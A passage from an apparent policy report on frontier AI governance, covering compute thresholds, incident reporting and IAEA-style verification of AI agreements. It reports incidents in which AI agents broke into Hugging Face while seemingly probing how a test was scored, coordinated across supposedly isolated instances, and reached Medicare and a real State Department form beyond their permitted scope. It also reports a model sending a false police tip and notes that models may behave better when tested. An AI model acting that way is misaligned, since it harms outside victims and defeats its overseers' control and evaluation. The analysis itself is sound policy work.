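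Both thresholds will catch fewer models of a given capability over time. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about 27 months. Epoch's estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the drop could take 17 to 47 months. By then the model would no longer be at the frontier, but it would be just as capable, and many more companies could afford to build it.

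Training after the main run has a similar effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to use tools. Most of these techniques improved results on relevant tests more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A company could therefore train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, use another 6 × 10^23 for fine-tuning, and get results on some tasks that would otherwise have taken 3 × 10^26. California's law counts later training towards the total, but this model's total would be only about 6.1 × 10^25.

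Lowering the threshold each year would help, though it would also draw in more small developers. The EU has a better solution. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results and number of users, though it has to know about the model first. California's officials can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

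### Which incidents count

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
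| New York's RAISE Act | Adopted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| US task force statement | No legal force of its own | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately |

The EU's Code of Practice sets the most detailed timetable. A company that has signed it must send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay.

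California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, like the one in the earlier example, takes in that much in less than 15 minutes.

The US federal government has no such statute. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just set up to coordinate AI policy, told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But they didn't specify how they would monitor compliance or what the penalty would be, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios.

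This statement did not create a legal duty, because that requires a statute or a regulation made under one, and the task force cited neither. Its members' later remarks fit this reading. According to Stan, they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that two days after the meeting, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still discussing mandatory reporting as a possibility. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that Scott Kupor, a vice chair, pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Product liability law can make a company pay for damage, but it doesn't generally require the company to tell the government about an escaped model.

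A developer would still be unwise to ignore the statement, because the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, helps lead the task force.

The day after that first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines incidents better than the statutes do. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance covers any "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, which neither California's law nor the EU's definition of a serious incident includes.

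Most binding reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) interprets California's law as requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer would know about the theft but might never learn of the damage, which would happen on someone else's computers. Only one of the law's four categories of reportable incident requires no confirmed harm, and it covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

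*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civil nuclear power and aviation as "security-critical" and makes reporting mandatory, but its regime applies only after deployment.

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the incident, as it might for military use. They then check a short list of events that always require escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, and loss of the developer's control. This list is based on the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report. The remaining criteria cover patterns among related incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near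 misses. Assessors then escalate the incident, discard it or issue an alert.

The pattern criterion addresses a common weakness, which is that an assessor who looks at incidents one at a time may dismiss ten small breakouts with the same cause. EU rules already require financial firms to count related computer failures together, but neither California's law nor the AI Act has a working equivalent.

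The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents, most of them real. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. This is a modest test, since they also designed the criteria. They rated two of the escalated incidents, involving sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, at level 4 on a five-level severity scale, but neither reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. They attribute this to gaps in the scale, probably rightly, but it means their own judgement decided the result.

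### Hugging Face and Medicare

A developer may learn that it caused an incident only after the victim has disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

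OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Investigators could hardly have established this within 72 hours.

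The other case took much longer. An OpenAI agent gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The company learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Developer found out | 20 July | August |
| Victim found out | By 16 July | 10 September |
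| From access to the developer's discovery | 7 to 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From the developer's discovery to telling the victim | The victim already knew of the attack | 10 to 40 days |

The ranges for Medicare depend on which day in August OpenAI found out. Even if it found out on 31 August, it would have missed a 72-hour deadline. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it found out on or after 26 August. But at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI found out, and a deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay.

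California's law probably didn't require a report in either case. Unless somebody was hurt, the category that fits best is a model deceiving its developer, which requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a report had been due, it would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to warn the Australian government. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the Hugging Face attack would probably count as a loss of the developer's control and be escalated directly to the international level.

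As in the Medicare case, developers reported other incidents only after a delay. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

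### Why developers hold back

Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and they have reasons not to report the ones they have. The most serious reason is probably liability. A candid report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor needs this same information. In November, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters.

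Companies may also object to reporting because it could reveal trade secrets. To explain why an agent broke out, a company may have to describe how it trained the agent and which tools it provided. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice. If the companies do share this information with their rivals, secrecy can't be their main objection to reporting.

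The prospect of bad publicity also discourages disclosure, particularly by a company that is about to sell shares, but it doesn't always prevent it. In October, the same month it filed for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

Those applications also show how hard it can be to tell what counts as an incident. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one and used it instead. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department's systems were not compromised. A company could honestly conclude that this wasn't a security incident, although it fits the new federal definition of a control incident well.

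In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about loss of control over unreleased models. The groups were campaigning for stricter laws, but the record of late disclosures supports their claim. The record doesn't show how much of the delay was deliberate, which matters because remedies for concealment do little to fix poor monitoring.

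### Deadlines, protection and whistleblowers

California's expert panel wants to cut the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. This seems reasonable if the first notice only has to cover what happened, who is affected and whether the problem is continuing. The explanation could come later, as it does under the EU's Code.

A short deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident perversely favors companies that rarely check their logs, because they have fewer incidents to report. An authority could correct this by also setting a deadline for checking, for example by requiring developers to review, within seven days, the records of any agent that had internet access. If OpenAI had done this successfully in June, it would have found the Medicare access by the 25th. The federal guidance asks companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, which would make such a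 rule workable, but the guidance is voluntary.

Legal protection can encourage prompt reports. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA within ten days have usually avoided a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA learns of many near misses this way, because pilots gain protection by reporting mistakes that nobody else noticed.

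In November the US task force took up the same idea, but accounts differ on who would get liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer attacks, and CNA similarly refers to operators of critical infrastructure.

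It makes more sense to protect victims, such as a hospital that reports a break-in by somebody else's AI agent. The hospital doesn't deserve a fine unless its security was poor. For developers, a law could keep a prompt notice from being used in court as evidence against the company. The company would still be responsible for its conduct, and the victim could sue using other evidence. The company would lose this protection if the notice was late or misleading.

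Whistleblowers help most when a company is concealing something. California protects certain employees of frontier developers, while New York's law has no such protection, as Kwon and Casper note. California's panel would extend it to contractors and former employees. This is sensible, since outside testers often see results that most of a company's staff don't. But no whistleblower could have reported the Medicare access in June if nobody at OpenAI had noticed it.

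An authority should therefore take reports from victims too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that are open to users and people who have been harmed, as well as to companies. The registry that Hinton, Bengio and the other scientists requested could work this way. In the Hugging Face case, the registry would have received its first report four days before OpenAI knew what to send.

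### An early-warning system

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Mehta proposes a two-layer early-warning system for models that companies use internally.

The first layer gets warnings to people who can act on them. "Finders", such as company evaluators, outside testers and independent researchers, tell a government coordinator about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and failed safety training. The coordinator ranks each report by severity and sends it to a working group on cyber threats, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or model theft. Each group has agreed in advance on responses, such as cutting a model off from the network. If one company's test environment leaked, the coordinator could warn other companies before they ran the same kind of test.

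The second layer turns routine reports into three scores, which determine how tightly a company must control a model. The first score, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both of which run from 0 to 1:

ECAR = compute × autonomy × reach

A hypothetical model has compute of 4 × 10^26 and autonomy of 0.8. In an isolated environment its reach might be 0.05, which gives a score of 1.6 × 10^25. If the company then connects the model to its code and training systems, reach might rise to 0.5, which increases the score tenfold to 1.6 × 10^26 without any further training. A compute threshold would miss this change, and under current laws the company might well class it as minor.

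The second score adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by how independent they were and how much access they had. Mehta's illustrative weights for access run from 1.0 for full access to the model's internals to 0.2 for an ordinary user's access. A thousand hours of testing by a fully independent institute would count as 200 if the institute had ordinary access, but as 700 if it could also fine-tune the model. Developers would then have a reason to give outside testers more access.

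The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, such as when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks. This score is the easiest to distort, because some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it. Mehta acknowledges this problem, and it is one reason the design gives credit for independent testing.

A company could not calculate its own autonomy or reach score without information from every other developer, because the scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. If each country or bloc had a separate coordinator, the American one might score a model against American rivals without knowing about a more autonomous system in China. The relative scale also means that a model's autonomy score falls when a competitor builds something more autonomous, even though the model itself is no less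 dangerous. An authority that adopted these scores would do better to use a fixed scale and revise it openly from time to time.

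## Checking whether the reports are true

Mehta's scores, like most reports that developers file, depend on figures the company supplies about itself. A company could exaggerate its safety testing or omit a cluster of chips from its list, and its paperwork would still look consistent. An authority therefore needs verification, which means independently checking whether a declaration (a formal statement of what a state or developer has or does) is true and complete.

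Checking that a report is complete is much harder than checking that its statements are true. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has decades of experience with both, and its worst failures involved things that states had left out of their reports.

### How the IAEA checks a state

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and the plants that handle it. They also send the IAEA the design of each new plant, so inspectors can look for hidden rooms and pipes during construction.

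Inspectors then audit the material much as an accountant audits a warehouse. Each plant measures its stock and records everything that enters or leaves. The inspectors check the records, take some measurements of their own and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If inspectors find only 118.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements could be slightly wrong.

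Seals and cameras save inspectors work. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody touched it between visits, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. Its deadlines for detection are based on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon.

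| Material | Significant quantity | Aim to detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Accounting alone can't meet these goals at a very large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely more on cameras and on watching the process.

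Routine inspections normally cover only agreed points inside declared plants. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access. Accepting it is voluntary, and about 140 states have it in force. Those states must declare more, including nuclear research, uranium mines and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They wipe surfaces with cloths, because enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later.

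Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) that IAEA analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other material, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. To deceive the analysts, a state has to make its false report consistent with all of this information. The analysts reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

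### Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. In other buildings on the same site, which they had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were developing a way to enrich uranium for a bomb. The IAEA discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN gave inspectors sweeping access. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away. Iraq's accounts of its declared material had been accurate, but the IAEA had no good way of looking for anything else. Governments agreed on the Additional Protocol largely because of this case.

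North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two places that looked like stores for the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both, as its agreement with North Korea allowed. North Korea refused, announced a month later that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

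The inspectors did well to catch a false declaration from a few samples. But a right to enter a suspicious site is of little use against a government that is willing to accept the consequences of refusing entry.

In September 2007 an Israeli air raid destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. The United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and built something else there. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria, which had never accepted the Additional Protocol, refused them further access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. An inspectorate without spies or satellites depends on governments that have them, and those governments may have reasons to delay sharing their evidence.

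In 2002, an opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and gave the IAEA unusually close access in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

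In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but by November 2025 they had been unable to check this stock for five months. The goal is to check such material every month. Once inspectors lose track of material, they may never fully reconstruct what happened to it, even if the state lets them back in.

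### What an AI inspectorate would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from the IAEA's approach and adapted it to AI, with the help of 18 expert interviews. They deal only with large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for months. An inspector has to establish four things:

1. The developer really did the computing it declared.
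2. The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large jobs.
4. Nobody has a large collection of chips hidden somewhere else.

A cheat needs only one gap and will look for the widest, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

- Security features in AI chips, so that the chips sign a record of the jobs they run.
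- Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job.
- Sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, combined with tests of the developer's records.
- Whistleblower programmes.
- Interviews with staff.
- National intelligence.

Only the last three layers could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get round the layers that use chips, taps and sensors.

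Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long individual verification methods would take to design and introduce. They rate a method's feasibility "high" if they know of no major technical hurdle, and "medium" if it still needs an invention that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year.

| Method | What it would show | Feasibility | Time needed |
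|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Where the declared chips should be | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centres | Whether they are there | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint checks at data centre gates | Whether anyone takes chips out | High | Under 2 years |
| Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | High | Under 1 year |
| Detailed logs of training runs | What the developer says it did | High | Under 1 year |
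| Re-running parts of the logged work | Whether the logs are true | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips that reveal their location by signal timing | Roughly where each chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| A tamper-proof unit attached to each chip | What the chip is doing | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimated times run from when governments make that commitment, so a method that was two years away in 2024 may still be two years away now.

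Funding has been scarce too. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems they listed were getting little or no attention by early 2025. The main exception was work on the tamper-proof units, which received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. That is far less than a frontier developer spends on a single large training run.

### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to track than finished models because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and follow it from owner to owner. Chips already in use would be harder to track, since there were millions of them by 2024 and nobody had kept a central record.

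Inspectors could look for secret data centres instead, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be less reliable. A satellite can spot a large new building with a lot of cooling equipment, but it probably can't tell whether the computers inside are for AI. Power use is a better clue. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, which should be visible on an electricity grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state could power a site off the grid. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, each of which could look unremarkable.

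Suppose an authority has a list of 100 declared data centres, and five of them are breaking the rules. Inspectors choose 20 at random. They miss all five offenders only if every one is among the 80 sites they don't visit:

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

So they have about a 68% chance of reaching at least one offender. This changes quickly with the assumptions:

- If they visit 37 sites, the chance rises to 91%.
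- If they visit 20 sites this year and choose another 20 at random next year, it reaches 90% over the two years, provided the same five sites keep breaking the rules.
- If only one site is breaking the rules, 20 visits have a 20% chance of reaching it.
- If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they walk past, the chance of catching anyone in 20 visits falls from 68% to 41%.

Random visits are a good way to discourage cheating at declared sites, since a company can't know which site comes next. The calculation doesn't cover undeclared sites, because inspectors draw their 20 from the list. If a state has a 101st data centre that it never declared, inspectors have no chance of visiting it, even if they visit all 100 declared sites. Better inspections also give a cheat more reason to move the work to undeclared sites, as Iraq did.

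Sampling the list can't reveal a 101st site that isn't on it, so the authority would have to find that site in some other way. If a registry covered every chip from the factory onwards, inspectors might notice that several thousand had gone missing. Companies that sell cooling equipment or transformers might remember an unusual customer.

### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to find out what the chips were used for. The most promising method is to repeat some of the computation. Developers regularly save the state of a model during training. For each segment between two saved states, a developer would also keep the data, the code and the settings, including the random seed. An inspector would pick a segment, rerun it from the first saved state and check whether the result roughly matches the second.

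This works well because the inspector needs to re-run only a sample. If a developer faked 50 segments out of 1,000, an inspector who re-ran 50 at random would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one fake, using 5% of the original computation. But the inspector would still have to recognise it as fake. A developer might construct false records that reproduce correctly when re-run, and Baker and colleagues say that catching these would need further tests, which researchers have yet to perfect. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that do the re-running.

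Re-running a declared job shows that it took place, but the data centre could have done another job as well. Inspectors would therefore add up the computing the chips could have done and subtract what the declared jobs needed, much as the IAEA looks for missing plutonium. Here too, the uncertainty grows with the size of the site. If inspectors can't explain 5% of the activity at a site with 100,000 chips, the gap is equivalent to 5,000 chips working in secret. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, 5,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days.

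Sensors could narrow that gap by measuring how much power the chips use, but precise results might require one on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Belfield mentions a simpler check: an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, so the company reveals very little.

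Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between chips. A data centre would arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links would be enough to run a chatbot but too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. However, the limits might have to be so strict that the chips could no longer handle images or video, which would make them much less useful to an honest company.

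Chips that kept their own records would give the clearest view. Many chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to ensure that they start only with approved software. That software could make each chip sign a certificate for every job it ran, and could slow the chip down unless it regularly received a new licence.

A state would own the chips it wanted to tamper with, and current security features are probably not strong enough to stop it. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of related technology. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

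### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can provide some information that chip records don't. For example, an engineer could explain why somebody had switched off a model's safeguards, while a log might show only that the model ran on 4 July.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, because they can't report a false statement they haven't seen. Staff would meet the inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting wouldn't identify anyone as an informer. The programme could also offer anonymity and financial rewards. Interviews would stick to an agreed list of subjects to protect trade secrets, but inspectors could still detect lies when employees' accounts contradicted each other.

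Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the violation within a year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 94% if 287 people know and 18% if 20 do.

A company or state that planned to cheat would choose the 20 people for their loyalty. People who share an employer also tend to share loyalties and fears, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. The true chances could therefore be well below these figures. The number of people involved may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering. But even a small team needs chips and electricity, which brings in suppliers and technicians who have less reason to keep quiet.

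National intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies, as it did in Syria. An AI authority would probably depend on them even more, because the other ways of finding hidden chips are weak. But it would have trouble checking what they told it. If the United States accused China of hiding a data centre, other members might ask for proof, and American officials might refuse to show it. On-site inspections would at least give the authority some evidence of its own.

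### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium taken from a site is missing from it afterwards. Copying an AI model leaves the original intact, so an inspector could count every file in the building and find nothing missing. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Accounting for chips avoids part of this problem, since nobody can copy a chip and anyone who steals a large model still needs many chips to run it at scale. It doesn't help if the stolen model does harm while running on only a few chips.

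Chips also have far more lawful uses than weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors who find uranium enriched to 90% in an ordinary power plant know that something is wrong, because power plants don't need it. The same AI chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so an authority would have to examine how people use them. It would therefore need to see much more of a company's business than the IAEA sees of a power company's.

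The amount of computing needed for a given level of AI performance also keeps falling. Epoch's estimate implies that it drops to an eighth in two years, whereas the IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades. A developer can also improve a model it already has without buying more chips. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification scheme could hold back a particular capability forever. They think a scheme should monitor the most advanced models, so that others have time to prepare before similar ones spread.

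The comparison is also weak because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, and like the other three, they accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and only at some civilian sites. An AI authority would need its strongest powers in these two countries, where the IAEA's are weakest, so the IAEA's success elsewhere is poor evidence that either government would let inspectors in.

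### Does the IAEA still make a useful model?

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, doubts that good inspections are enough. The IAEA can establish that a state has broken the rules, but it can't punish the state. It can only report the case to governments and the UN Security Council, where the outcome depends on the major powers. Iran's nuclear deal had unusually thorough inspections, but it still weakened badly after the United States changed its position. Wasil also points out that governments created the IAEA after everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb could do, whereas experts disagreed about the dangers of AI. This argument has lost some force since this year's break-ins, although scientists still disagree about what the break-ins mean.

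Wasil still sees value in verification. He thinks agreements go through good and bad periods, and that even a temporary one could give researchers time to make advanced AI safer. This seems right, but it means an authority should first build the methods it can introduce quickly. If an agreement may last only ten years, a method that takes five years to introduce is much less attractive than one that takes six months.

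Miles Brundage, who helped write the report on six layers of verification, is more sympathetic to the idea in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He thinks AI computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce them. But Iran was being bombed when he wrote the essay, even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings there. He thinks an "IAEA for AI" might be necessary but wouldn't resolve a serious conflict between states.

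Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but they couldn't tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. An AI authority could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, though not the thousand largest. It would have even more trouble telling whether a company had disabled a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

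The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although nobody knows yet. Annual inspections would be useless against changes that fast. AI systems that monitored a developer continuously might help, if both sides could trust them, and Brundage thinks the question deserves far more research.

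Krawec answers the critics by looking at individual tools. The usual objections to an "IAEA for AI" concern the organisation as a whole, but many of its methods have nothing to do with measuring radioactive material. She examined 24 of them and discusses three in detail:

- Open-source analysis. The IAEA's database collects news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check and label them. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without asking any government or company for permission.
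- Voluntary reporting. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra details of trade in uranium. AI developers could similarly publish more about their computing use and the results of safety tests. Krawec rates this as medium, because it depends on the companies' willingness.
- Inventory lists. The IAEA requires a full list of the nuclear material at each plant. A list of every chip and server in a data centre would be the equivalent. Krawec rates this as low for now, because somebody would need the power to demand it.

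The easiest tools to introduce are those that don't compel anyone to disclose information. A public database would be useful and cheap, but it would contain little about a model that a company uses only internally. A company with something to hide can also leave it out of a voluntary report.

Both tools are more useful when an authority has other information to compare them with. If a developer voluntarily reported that it had 80,000 chips, but shipping records and its suppliers' announcements pointed to 110,000, inspectors would know which data centres to visit first. They could then use some of their 20 visits on sites they suspected and choose the rest at random.

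## Governments that withhold information

An inspectorate's methods are of little use if a government keeps inspectors out or stops companies from answering their questions. Governments withhold information in four main ways, which often overlap.

| What the government does | Example | Probable motives |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an outside body | China kept American inspectors away from auditors' files until 2022 | Protecting state secrets, including military ones; avoiding embarrassment; bargaining |
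| Forbids a company to share | The United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Military advantage; commercial lead |
| Delays notice | China took nearly three months to report SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Avoiding embarrassment and economic losses |
| Shares selectively with allies | The United States reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them | Military advantage; bargaining |

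Officials usually cite security or sovereignty as the reason for withholding information, so outsiders have to guess at any other motives. The motives matter because they call for different remedies. Press coverage may lead a government that fears embarrassment to disclose the information, but it does much less against one that wants a military advantage. For example, if a model can find flaws in software, the first country to test it can repair its own systems and perhaps attack other countries' systems before those are repaired.

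Governments also withhold information to protect a commercial lead, because rivals can learn from test results how a company built its model. And a government that controls access to something valuable can trade that access for a concession elsewhere, such as lower tariffs.

### The June suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 Anthropic had two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to vetted organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

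On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Including employees fits American export law, which has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

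The letter didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of one. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could discover the same minor flaws. The company had an obvious commercial reason to play the problem down. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

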